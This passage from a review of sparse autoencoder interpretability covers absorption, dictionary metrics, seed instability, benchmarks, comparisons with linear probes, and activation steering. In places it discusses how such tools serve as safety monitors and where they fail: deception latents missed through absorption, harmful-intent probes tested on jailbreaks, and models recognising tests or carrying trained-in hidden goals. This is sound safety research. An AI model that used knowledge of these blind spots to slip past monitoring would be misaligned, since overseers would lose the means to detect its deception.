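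*Matryoshka* SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, address a different problem, which researchers call *absorption*. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for animals and another for dogs. A text about a dog should activate both, but the SAE can activate one fewer latent by adding the animal direction to the dog latent's direction. The animal latent then responds to every animal except dogs, so an inactive latent does not prove that a concept is absent.

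*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a training method that counters it. The method divides the dictionary into nested groups, for example the first 1,000 latents, the first 10,000 and the whole dictionary, and each group must reconstruct the activation by itself. If the dog latent lies outside the first group, that group still needs the animal latent to reconstruct activations from texts about dogs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a second training run, or a different level of sparsity, may still not yield the same useful latents.

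### Measuring a dictionary

Some latents stop activating on any input during training. Researchers count a latent as *dead* if it stays inactive over a large sample, often 10 million tokens. Dead latents waste computation and make a dictionary look larger than it is. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

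*Variance explained* measures how well the SAE copies activations. It compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (SAE's squared error) / (squared error of the average)

A small error can still matter a great deal if it falls on something the model needs. Researchers therefore also insert the reconstruction into the model in place of the original activation and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. *Loss recovered* puts the result on a scale whose zero point is the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

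loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The choice of which loss counts as 0% recovery can make an SAE look better than it is. Suppose the normal prediction loss is 2.0 and the SAE raises it to 2.2. If zeroing one MLP raises the loss to 3.0, the SAE recovers 80%. If zeroing the whole residual stream raises it to 12.0, the same 0.2 increase counts as 98% recovery. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on GPT-4's residual stream, but with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The 10% figure gives a much better idea of how much the SAE misses.

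None of these numbers measures whether the latents are meaningful. A dictionary with unlimited latents could memorise the activations and reconstruct each one with a single active latent. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues write in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) that the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of quality.

### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, about the simplest language model they could not already explain. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the neurons' activations. They focused on a dictionary with 4,096 latents, of which 168 were dead and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million. This dictionary recovered 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides, and the largest one recovered 94.5%.

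One latent responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. The share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was strongest. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the one whose activity best matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The team then trained a second model from a different random start and trained a new dictionary on its activations. The new dictionary contained a closely matching latent (correlation 0.91), which makes it less likely that the original latent was an accident of one training run.

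Larger dictionaries often split a latent into several narrower ones. One dictionary had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. Bricken and colleagues think the model itself may treat these cases separately, because the words likely to follow "the" differ between subjects. But they acknowledge that the sparsity penalty might have caused the split, since activating one latent for "the in physics" incurs a smaller penalty than activating one for "the" and another for physics. Either way, the number of latents in a dictionary doesn't reliably indicate the number of concepts in the model.

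Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs in the same year to the residual streams of two deeper open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They compared the latents with individual dimensions of the stream, random directions and the directions found by two older statistical methods. The latents got higher automated scores in the early layers. By layer 4 they no longer beat independent component analysis, one of the older methods, and in the final layer they scored little better than any of the alternatives. The team suggested that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that the labelling method may fail there because it used only a latent's inputs, while late latents are often easier to understand from their outputs.

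These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and many researchers doubted the method would scale. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance.

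| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Making the dictionary about eight times larger, from 4 million latents to 34 million, gave only about four times as many live latents. Larger dictionaries still helped with rare concepts, because the rarer a concept was in the data, the larger the dictionary usually had to be to contain a latent for it.

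Many of the latents were more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. A latent for transit infrastructure responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Another, for the Golden Gate Bridge, later became famous through a steering demonstration. The team also found latents related to deception, power-seeking, flattery and security flaws in code. They warned against reading much into the existence of these latents, because a model needs to represent lying to understand a novel about a liar. They also considered their set of latents incomplete.

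A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues released their work on GPT-4. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the latents were dead, which left nearly 15 million live ones, more than Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary had. Reconstruction improved predictably as they added latents and computing power. But larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the curve that best fitted the trend left some error however large the dictionary grew. This may be because activations contain noise, or structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture.

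### Dictionaries in use now

Outsiders cannot run these SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 because the models' weights are secret, so most academic work relies on open models with already trained SAEs. McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind released one of the broadest collections, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training and have between about 16,000 and 1 million latents. A penalty on latents that activate too often eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens. The collection also includes transcoders, a related tool for tracing computations, and versions adapted to the chat models.

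Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that the team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. According to the technical paper, the team is more interested in using existing SAEs to debug strange model behaviour than in inventing new designs.

A newer collection, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), comes from the developers of the Qwen models. It covers every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters, using TopK SAEs that have about 32,000 to 128,000 latents and almost no dead ones. The developers use the latents for routine engineering as well as research. For instance, they compare two benchmarks by checking how much the latents activated by their questions overlap. A large overlap suggests that the benchmarks test similar abilities.

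Researchers at Anthropic typically start from a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the latents that were active in it. They can then watch for those latents in other transcripts. In June 2026, Anthropic described two practical obstacles. First, an ordinary SAE produces a separate list of active latents for every token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands of activations to interpret, and a longer one millions. Second, many of these latents track syntax or particular words, which are seldom relevant to safety.

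*Turn-averaged* SAEs are one response. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, take the average of the activations over one whole turn of a conversation, either the user's or the assistant's, and train an SAE to reconstruct that average:

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

Here T is the number of tokens in the turn. Averaging tends to cancel details that vary from word to word, but it keeps anything present throughout the turn, such as the topic or tone. With 128 active latents per activation, an ordinary SAE produces 128,000 latent activations for a 1,000-token reply, while a turn-averaged SAE produces 128.

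The team trained an ordinary SAE and a turn-averaged SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with 32,768 latents each. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, and the model answered 95. The ordinary SAE's leading latents concerned digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged SAE had an active latent labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The researchers picked this example by hand because the contrast was clear, so they also ran comparisons on 2,000 turns.

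In one test, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the labels of the latents active in a turn and had to pick that turn from ten candidates. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with ordinary latents and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones, because ordinary latents often point to distinctive words. In another test, it chose which of two lists of labels described the turn more completely. Turn-averaged latents won 79.7% of their comparisons with the ordinary latents that had done best on the first test. Claude models had also written the labels and the reference summaries, so similarities in how these models write descriptions might have affected the result. A numerical similarity measure that used another company's model also ranked the turn-averaged latents first, but by a small margin.

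Averaging works better for a property that runs through a whole reply than for one that appears briefly. If a model considered deceiving the user for only five tokens out of 1,000, the average would barely reflect it. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, try to reduce word-level clutter without averaging. They keep a list for every token but train some latents to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens, since the meaning of a text usually changes more slowly than its words.

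### Labels and their scores

A new latent has only a number, and people usually label it from the texts on which it is most active. Those texts alone can mislead: Bricken and colleagues noticed that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples and show their unrelated uses only at weaker activity. They therefore drew texts from the whole range of activity.

One of the researchers then rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. A unit scored higher, up to 14 points, if the researcher could give a specific, confident description that fitted both the texts and the output tokens the unit promoted. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning the researcher could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. This was one person's judgement on a small sample, and nobody could rate 16 million latents this way.

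Language models now write most labels. In the standard procedure, researchers show a model the texts that most strongly activate a latent and ask for a short description. To score the description, they give it to a model without the true activations and ask it to predict how active the latent will be on each token of new texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Cunningham and colleagues published results for the first five latents in one dictionary rather than selecting the best cases. GPT-4's description of a latent linked mainly to the number 5 scored 0.57, and its description of one for parts of names scored 0.33. The description "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so it did not help predict the latent's activity.

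Predicting a latent's activity token by token takes a lot of compute. For Gemma Scope 2, researchers instead gave a model a latent's label and a shuffled list of texts, and the model had to separate the texts that activated the latent from those that did not. Latents that activated less often tended to score somewhat better. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open pipeline with five scoring methods that need less compute. One of them, *intervention scoring*, tests whether people or models can make sense of the effects of changing a latent, and it explains some latents that input-based methods miss.

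Templeton and colleagues tested whether a concept is present in the text when its latent is active. They asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each of four latents, from 0 if the proposed concept was irrelevant to the text to 3 if it cleanly matched. Strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and monuments. The ratings do not show whether a latent is active whenever its concept is present, and the team had picked these four latents because they were easy to describe.

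A label can also score well while being much too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that responded to "stop" at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" got a high automated score, although it wrongly predicts that the latent responds to every other use of the word. The label covers every case where the latent is active, but if only one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't", nine in ten of its predictions are false alarms. Randomly chosen comparison texts rarely reveal this, because few of them contain "stop" at all. A better test would include sentences such as "the bus stop is closed".

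In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for a latent's label. In their grading, selected top examples are weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen texts are moderate, and the strongest evidence comes from near misses and counterexamples that separate the latent from similar ones.

The survey also describes a case of the dead-salmon problem in which average label scores were similar, in several settings, for trained models and for models with randomised weights. Bricken and colleagues had earlier run a version of this check by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many latents for single words but could make little sense of the rest. Close inspection of the latents therefore revealed a difference that an average score may not show.

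### Active latents and used latents

An SAE learns from activations at one place in the model, and ordinary training gives it no information about what later layers do with them. Like a probe, a latent may therefore track a pattern that the model never uses.

SAE training doesn't use a latent's effect on the model's output, so that effect can serve as an independent check on the latent's label. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held the latent at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the model began to produce Arabic script. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that responded to apostrophes, the score for "s" dropped the most, and "s" often follows an apostrophe.

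Such checks support a latent's label for the texts on which researchers ran them. Automated labelling usually omits these checks and relies on the texts that activate a latent. Someone who finds a latent labelled "deception" in an open dictionary knows roughly what kind of text activates it, but would have to change the latent while the model runs to find out whether the model's answers depend on it.

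## Tests of extracted features against known answers and simpler methods

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers cannot check a dictionary against one. Instead, they can train an SAE on an untrained network, retrain the SAE from a different starting point, or look for a concept such as spelling, where they know which words should match. They can also build artificial data from features they chose, or test whether the dictionary beats a simpler method at a useful task.

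### Random networks and random dictionaries

If labels describe what a model has learned, they should fit much worse when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, then used each label to judge which highlighted words in other texts really activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model.

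Random networks may produce latents that are easy to label because text already has structure. For example, the token "short" enters the network as the same vector every time, and random layers may preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to learn a latent for "short". When the team gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector as a control, the label scores fell to about chance. The variety of tokens that activated a latent grew from layer to layer in trained networks, while latents from random networks tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. An SAE can therefore get a high average label score by detecting individual words, without finding anything the model has learned.

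*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained models and kept part of the SAE random instead. One version froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values. Another froze the encoder's directions, so training could adjust only the latents' thresholds and the decoder. A third, the *soft-frozen* decoder, let each direction move but kept its *cosine similarity* to its starting value at 0.8 or more. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1, so it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

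| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting labelled concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen SAE can still learn to some extent. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, enough to bring it from right angles with a feature to a similarity of 0.6. Purely random directions might therefore do worse. Even so, a label score of 0.90 proves little, because an SAE with this limit on its directions scores almost the same.

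### Changing only the random seed

A *seed* determines the random numbers from which SAE training starts. If SAEs uncover the features a model really has, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm paired the 32,768 latents of one with those of the other to maximize overall similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Only 42% of latents were shared. For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, 30% were.

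Even with nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some unmatched latents had convincing labels. In the first pair, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE misses interpretable latents that another run would find, so an auditor cannot treat its latents as a complete list. Older SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed with one another more than TopK SAEs did.

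Some of this disagreement may be harmless. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each latent, comparing only decoder directions. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, but most latents reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable latents were active on fewer tokens (0.18%, against 0.44% for stable ones) and more often responded to word fragments. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when the team removed four times as many.

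The team also found that the unstable latents from different runs covered largely the same region of activation space. This could happen if a model stores something in a plane, as with the circle that represents the days of the week. Many sets of directions can describe a plane equally well, and the seed could determine which set an SAE learns. However, the shared region had an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, so agreement on the region is far weaker than agreement on directions. Because the team measured damage on ordinary text, a latent that mattered only in rare, dangerous situations would have looked unimportant.

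### First letters, splitting and absorption

A word's first letter is easy to check, so spelling offers a concept with known answers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the latents that matched it in Google DeepMind's SAEs for the model.

Sometimes an SAE used two latents for the same letter. One SAE, for example, had a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". This *feature splitting* is mostly a nuisance, because a researcher who finds both latents can combine them. The team detected splits by adding latents to a probe one at a time and checking whether each addition clearly improved its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses.

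Absorption, the problem that Matryoshka SAEs try to reduce, is harder to notice. One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It responded to most such words but not to "short", which instead activated a second latent that responded to "short" in any capitalisation. The second latent's direction overlapped only about a fifth as much with the probe's "starts with S" direction, but the latent was about five times as active, so it added about as much "starts with S" to the activation as the first latent normally did.

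An ablation confirmed that the model used the "starts with S" information in the "short" latent. Removing this latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. When the team first subtracted the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

The SAE's training objective rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, and both have strength 1 whenever the word is "short". Two separate latents reconstruct the activation exactly with codes of 1 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them also reconstructs it exactly, with a code of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Chanin and colleagues saw the same result in a toy experiment with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently.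 When one feature occurred only together with a second, the first feature's latent absorbed the second's direction.

The team found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Wider dictionaries have more latents for specific concepts, and these can absorb general ones. A developer who monitored a latent for deception could therefore miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

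### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents, then compared each true direction with its nearest latent.

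| Type of SAE | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equally common features, the three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK did so even though only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. This is possible because, with so many directions in so few dimensions, many different sets of 20 can approximate the same activation. When frequencies varied, as they do in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance but found almost only the most common features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the features behind the data.

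The test is harder than real activations in that its features interfere with each other more. By the rule from the toy models, √(k/n), typical interference is √(20/100), or about 0.45, whereas it would be about 0.26 for an SAE with 160 active latents on Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. But TopK scored nearly perfectly when features were equally common, so the data contained enough information to recover them. TopK also had the advantage of the right k, which nobody knows for a language model. In a separate synthetic test by Chen and colleagues, as Lamsiyah and colleagues report, TopK recovered 98.4% of features with k set to 20 and only 23.4% with k set to 50.

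### Benchmarks for dictionaries

Developers of new SAE designs usually compare them on *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of automated tests. Some measure how well a few latents can detect labelled concepts, how well a latent's label predicts when it is active, and whether editing latents can change one fact about a person or place without changing others. In *spurious correlation removal*, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they ablate latents linked to gender. *Targeted probe perturbation* tests whether ablating the latents for one category, such as a profession, damages the probe for that category more than the probes for other categories.

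Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the benchmarks by rerunning them with new seeds, tracking their scores during training, and comparing the scores with the truth on synthetic data. The last two of those benchmarks failed. When researchers ablated 500 latents, scores on both fell as training went on, as if training made the SAE worse. When they ablated 50, the score for targeted probe perturbation varied between reruns on the same SAE by 23% of its average. Chanin recommends dropping both benchmarks.

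The most reliable test measured how well a few latents detect concepts, using 113 datasets instead of the original 5. Even this test did not separate similar designs well. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. A small improvement on one of the other 27 scores could easily be due to the random seed.

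SAEs do better when compared with a model's own neurons. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (EACL 2026) tested how well individual neurons and SAE latents separate concepts. They recorded each unit's activity on texts about different concepts and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the resulting distributions, which is zero if the distributions are identical and largest if they do not overlap. Across five datasets, latents from Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1 separated concepts better than the models' neurons did. Partly suppressing latents also removed a concept more precisely than partly suppressing neurons. SAEs thus reduce polysemanticity for the concepts in these datasets, although a latent that separates two concepts well may not reappear when the SAE is retrained.

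### Comparison with plain probes

A developer who wants to detect one property can train a linear probe directly on labelled activations or train a probe on a few SAE latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on a wide range of datasets, including under conditions where they expected SAEs to help, such as scarce or corrupted labels. SAE probes had no consistent advantage. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they built a stronger baseline.

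Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025 for a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They had expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data, since a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests with *jailbreaks* (text added to get past a model's refusals) and harmless tasks with harmful-looking content, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from other sources and included new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms for words in the request.

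The linear probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar examples. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit it and did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

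One reason for the gap is that an SAE discards part of the activation. If x is the activation, x̂ the SAE's reconstruction and e the error, then x = x̂ + e. A linear probe with weights w computes

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

while a probe on the reconstruction has only the first term. SAE training keeps whatever most reduces the squared error on general text, so a distinction that matters for safety can end up mostly in e. Smith and colleagues found that probes trained on the reconstruction scored about 0.05 lower than probes on the full activation on unfamiliar data, against 0.002 lower on familiar test data. A larger dictionary may not fix this. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs of different sizes and sparsities largely failed on the same tokens.

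Labels also give a linear probe an advantage because they define the property it has to detect. People decide what counts as harmful intent, and the category may combine dozens of the model's own concepts. A linear probe can weight thousands of activation entries to fit that definition, whereas a probe on a few latents is limited to categories the SAE learned without training on the task. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAEs had missed a concept the model has or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent. In either case, the linear probe is the better choice for a developer who needs a monitor.

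*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents that predict Gemma 3 models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions also cause those mistakes. Many of these latents tracked the format of the prompt, the topic or the order of the answers. After the team filtered those out, editing the remaining latents shifted the models' preferences more than editing random active latents did, but it rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

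### Finding what nobody thought to label

A probe finds only what its labels describe. Defenders of SAEs reply that a dictionary is most useful before anyone knows what to label. For example, in an early version of the harmful-intent study, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The team realised that the harmless dataset contained questions, while every harmful request was an instruction. They corrected this and other differences in format before comparing the methods, so the linear probe benefited from a correction that the SAE had prompted.

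Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets without using an SAE, by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. That method requires a labelled dataset, so it is less help to an auditor who has only a strange transcript and no hypothesis. Researchers have used SAEs in that situation to find a hidden goal that others had trained into a model.

Lamsiyah and colleagues' October 2026 survey supports a limited role of this kind. It finds that SAEs can recover known features from artificial data that fits their assumptions. When a search for a concept in a language model fails, the cause could be the choice of layer, the sparsity rule, the training texts or the encoder, and reconstruction scores do not show which. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that many labels predict when latents will be active, but they require separate causal tests before anyone concludes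 that the model uses those latents.

According to the survey, how useful SAEs are depends on the task and what they are compared with. For instance, SAE classifiers have beaten some simple baselines, but their advantage shrank when researchers let the ordinary probe also combine information from the whole text. The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. It describes an SAE as more worthwhile when researchers can reuse one set of latents across many questions, or when the SAE has a demonstrated advantage in precision or cost.

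### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority because of negative results on several tasks. Their own task might have suited SAEs badly, but they also cited other teams' negative results on removing knowledge from models and on steering. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods.

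In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from near-complete reverse-engineering and towards problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe. The team recommends that researchers choose a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks the larger goal, and try the simplest methods first. For example, researchers studying hidden goals could try to find one that colleagues have trained into a model. The team still welcomes open-ended exploration, but suggests limiting it to about two weeks before looking for a task that can validate the results.

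The team's own work on SAEs is one of its main reasons. The team spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given level of sparsity without knowing how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. It learned far more from comparing SAEs with probes. The post also argues that models now show behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception and recognising that they are being tested. Most existing tools work poorly on this behaviour because it involves large models, long reasoning and many steps of action. A companion post from Google DeepMind adds that interpretability is good at producing surprising hypotheses but weak at complete or precise explanations. The team therefore hopes to gather evidence about why a model misbehaved in a particular case, rather than prove that a model is safe.

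A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI made the opposite case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, which reveals little and can mislead. With a proper debugger, a programmer can find many wrong assumptions at once. Future AI may also differ greatly from current models, and a developer who knows why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

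Gao also argues that ambitious interpretability work has a way to measure progress. The strictest tests of an explanation still give every existing method a score of zero, which leaves plenty of room to improve. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. These circuits come from small models that the team trained to have few connections, and it is still unknown whether the approach extends to existing models. But the circuits do not depend on SAEs, so the negative results for SAEs are not evidence against this approach.

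One commenter on Gao's essay thinks full understanding is unattainable even in principle, because being certain about a single answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could make it wrong. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends ambitious research, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that a ten-year limit would have discouraged such work. Google DeepMind does not ask ambitious researchers to stop. It regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and would judge it by results on practical tasks, as it does its own work.

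## Steering experiments: changing behaviour by editing activations

Researchers have compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, including steering. Steering also tests whether a latent affects the model's answers, which labels and reconstruction scores can't show.

### Two ways to edit an activation

The simplest edit adds a direction, v, to an activation, h, usually in the residual stream and at every token:

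h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α reverses its direction. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can turn it on or off at any point in a conversation.

One source of directions is a set of contrasting texts. To find a direction for politeness, a researcher could record a layer's activations on polite and rude replies and subtract one average from the other:

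v = (average activation on polite replies) − (average activation on rude replies)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, but v keeps every difference between them, so if the polite replies are also longer, v partly represents length. An SAE provides directions without labelled examples, because each latent's decoder direction, d, can be used as v.

With an SAE, researchers can also *clamp* a latent, which means holding it at a chosen value, c. If its current strength is f, the edit is

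h′ = h + (c − f)d

Changing one code from f to c changes the SAE's reconstruction by (c − f)d. The researcher then adds back the original reconstruction error, so the model keeps what the SAE failed to capture.

| Latent's strength before the edit | After adding 8d | After clamping to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 |
| 12 | 20 | 8 |

Clamping to a positive value can weaken a concept that was already strong, as in the last row. Clamping to 0 ablates the latent.

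Whether a given α is large or small depends on the typical length of the activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B at the layers they steered. Adding a direction of length 1 with α = 10 is therefore a large change in Llama, over a quarter of the activation's length, but a negligible one in Qwen.

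### From the Golden Gate Bridge to social bias

The best-known demonstration dates from May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. That same week, Anthropic's announcement *Golden Gate Claude* reported that strengthening the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model's replies focus on the bridge. The public could talk to the steered model for a short time.

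*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique from the following month, objects to naming latents after their strongest examples. Most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The steering demonstration doesn't answer this objection, because it activates the latent strongly, which is when the label fits best.

One vivid example also can't establish how reliable steering is. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested 29 latents from the same model, all related to social bias and political ideology. Researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and measured the model's accuracy on two tests of general and medical knowledge. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 for all 29 latents, which surprised the team. It fell sharply outside that range, and at the extremes the model sometimes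 became unusable.

Within the usable range, many latents had the expected effects. Strengthening one labelled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and strengthening one for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%. But the anti-abortion latent also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration latent increased them by only 3.9%.

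Strengthening a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. That label described only the topic of the texts that activated the latent, so a developer trying to make the model fairer could not have predicted from the label whether strengthening the latent would make answers more or less biased.

Two latents, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine categories of one test. At strength 5, the multiple-perspectives latent reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without making the answers less accurate. Anthropic cautions that the estimates are noisy because they rest on ten sampled answers per multiple-choice question. The edit applied to the user's question as well as the model's reply, so the model may have read some questions differently. In a small comparison,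 prompting had intended and unintended effects similar to those of steering.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steered a newer Anthropic model using directions computed from contrasting texts instead of taken from an SAE. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral text, because these had sometimes affected the results. They stress that the resulting emotion directions represent concepts of emotions and are not evidence that the model feels anything.

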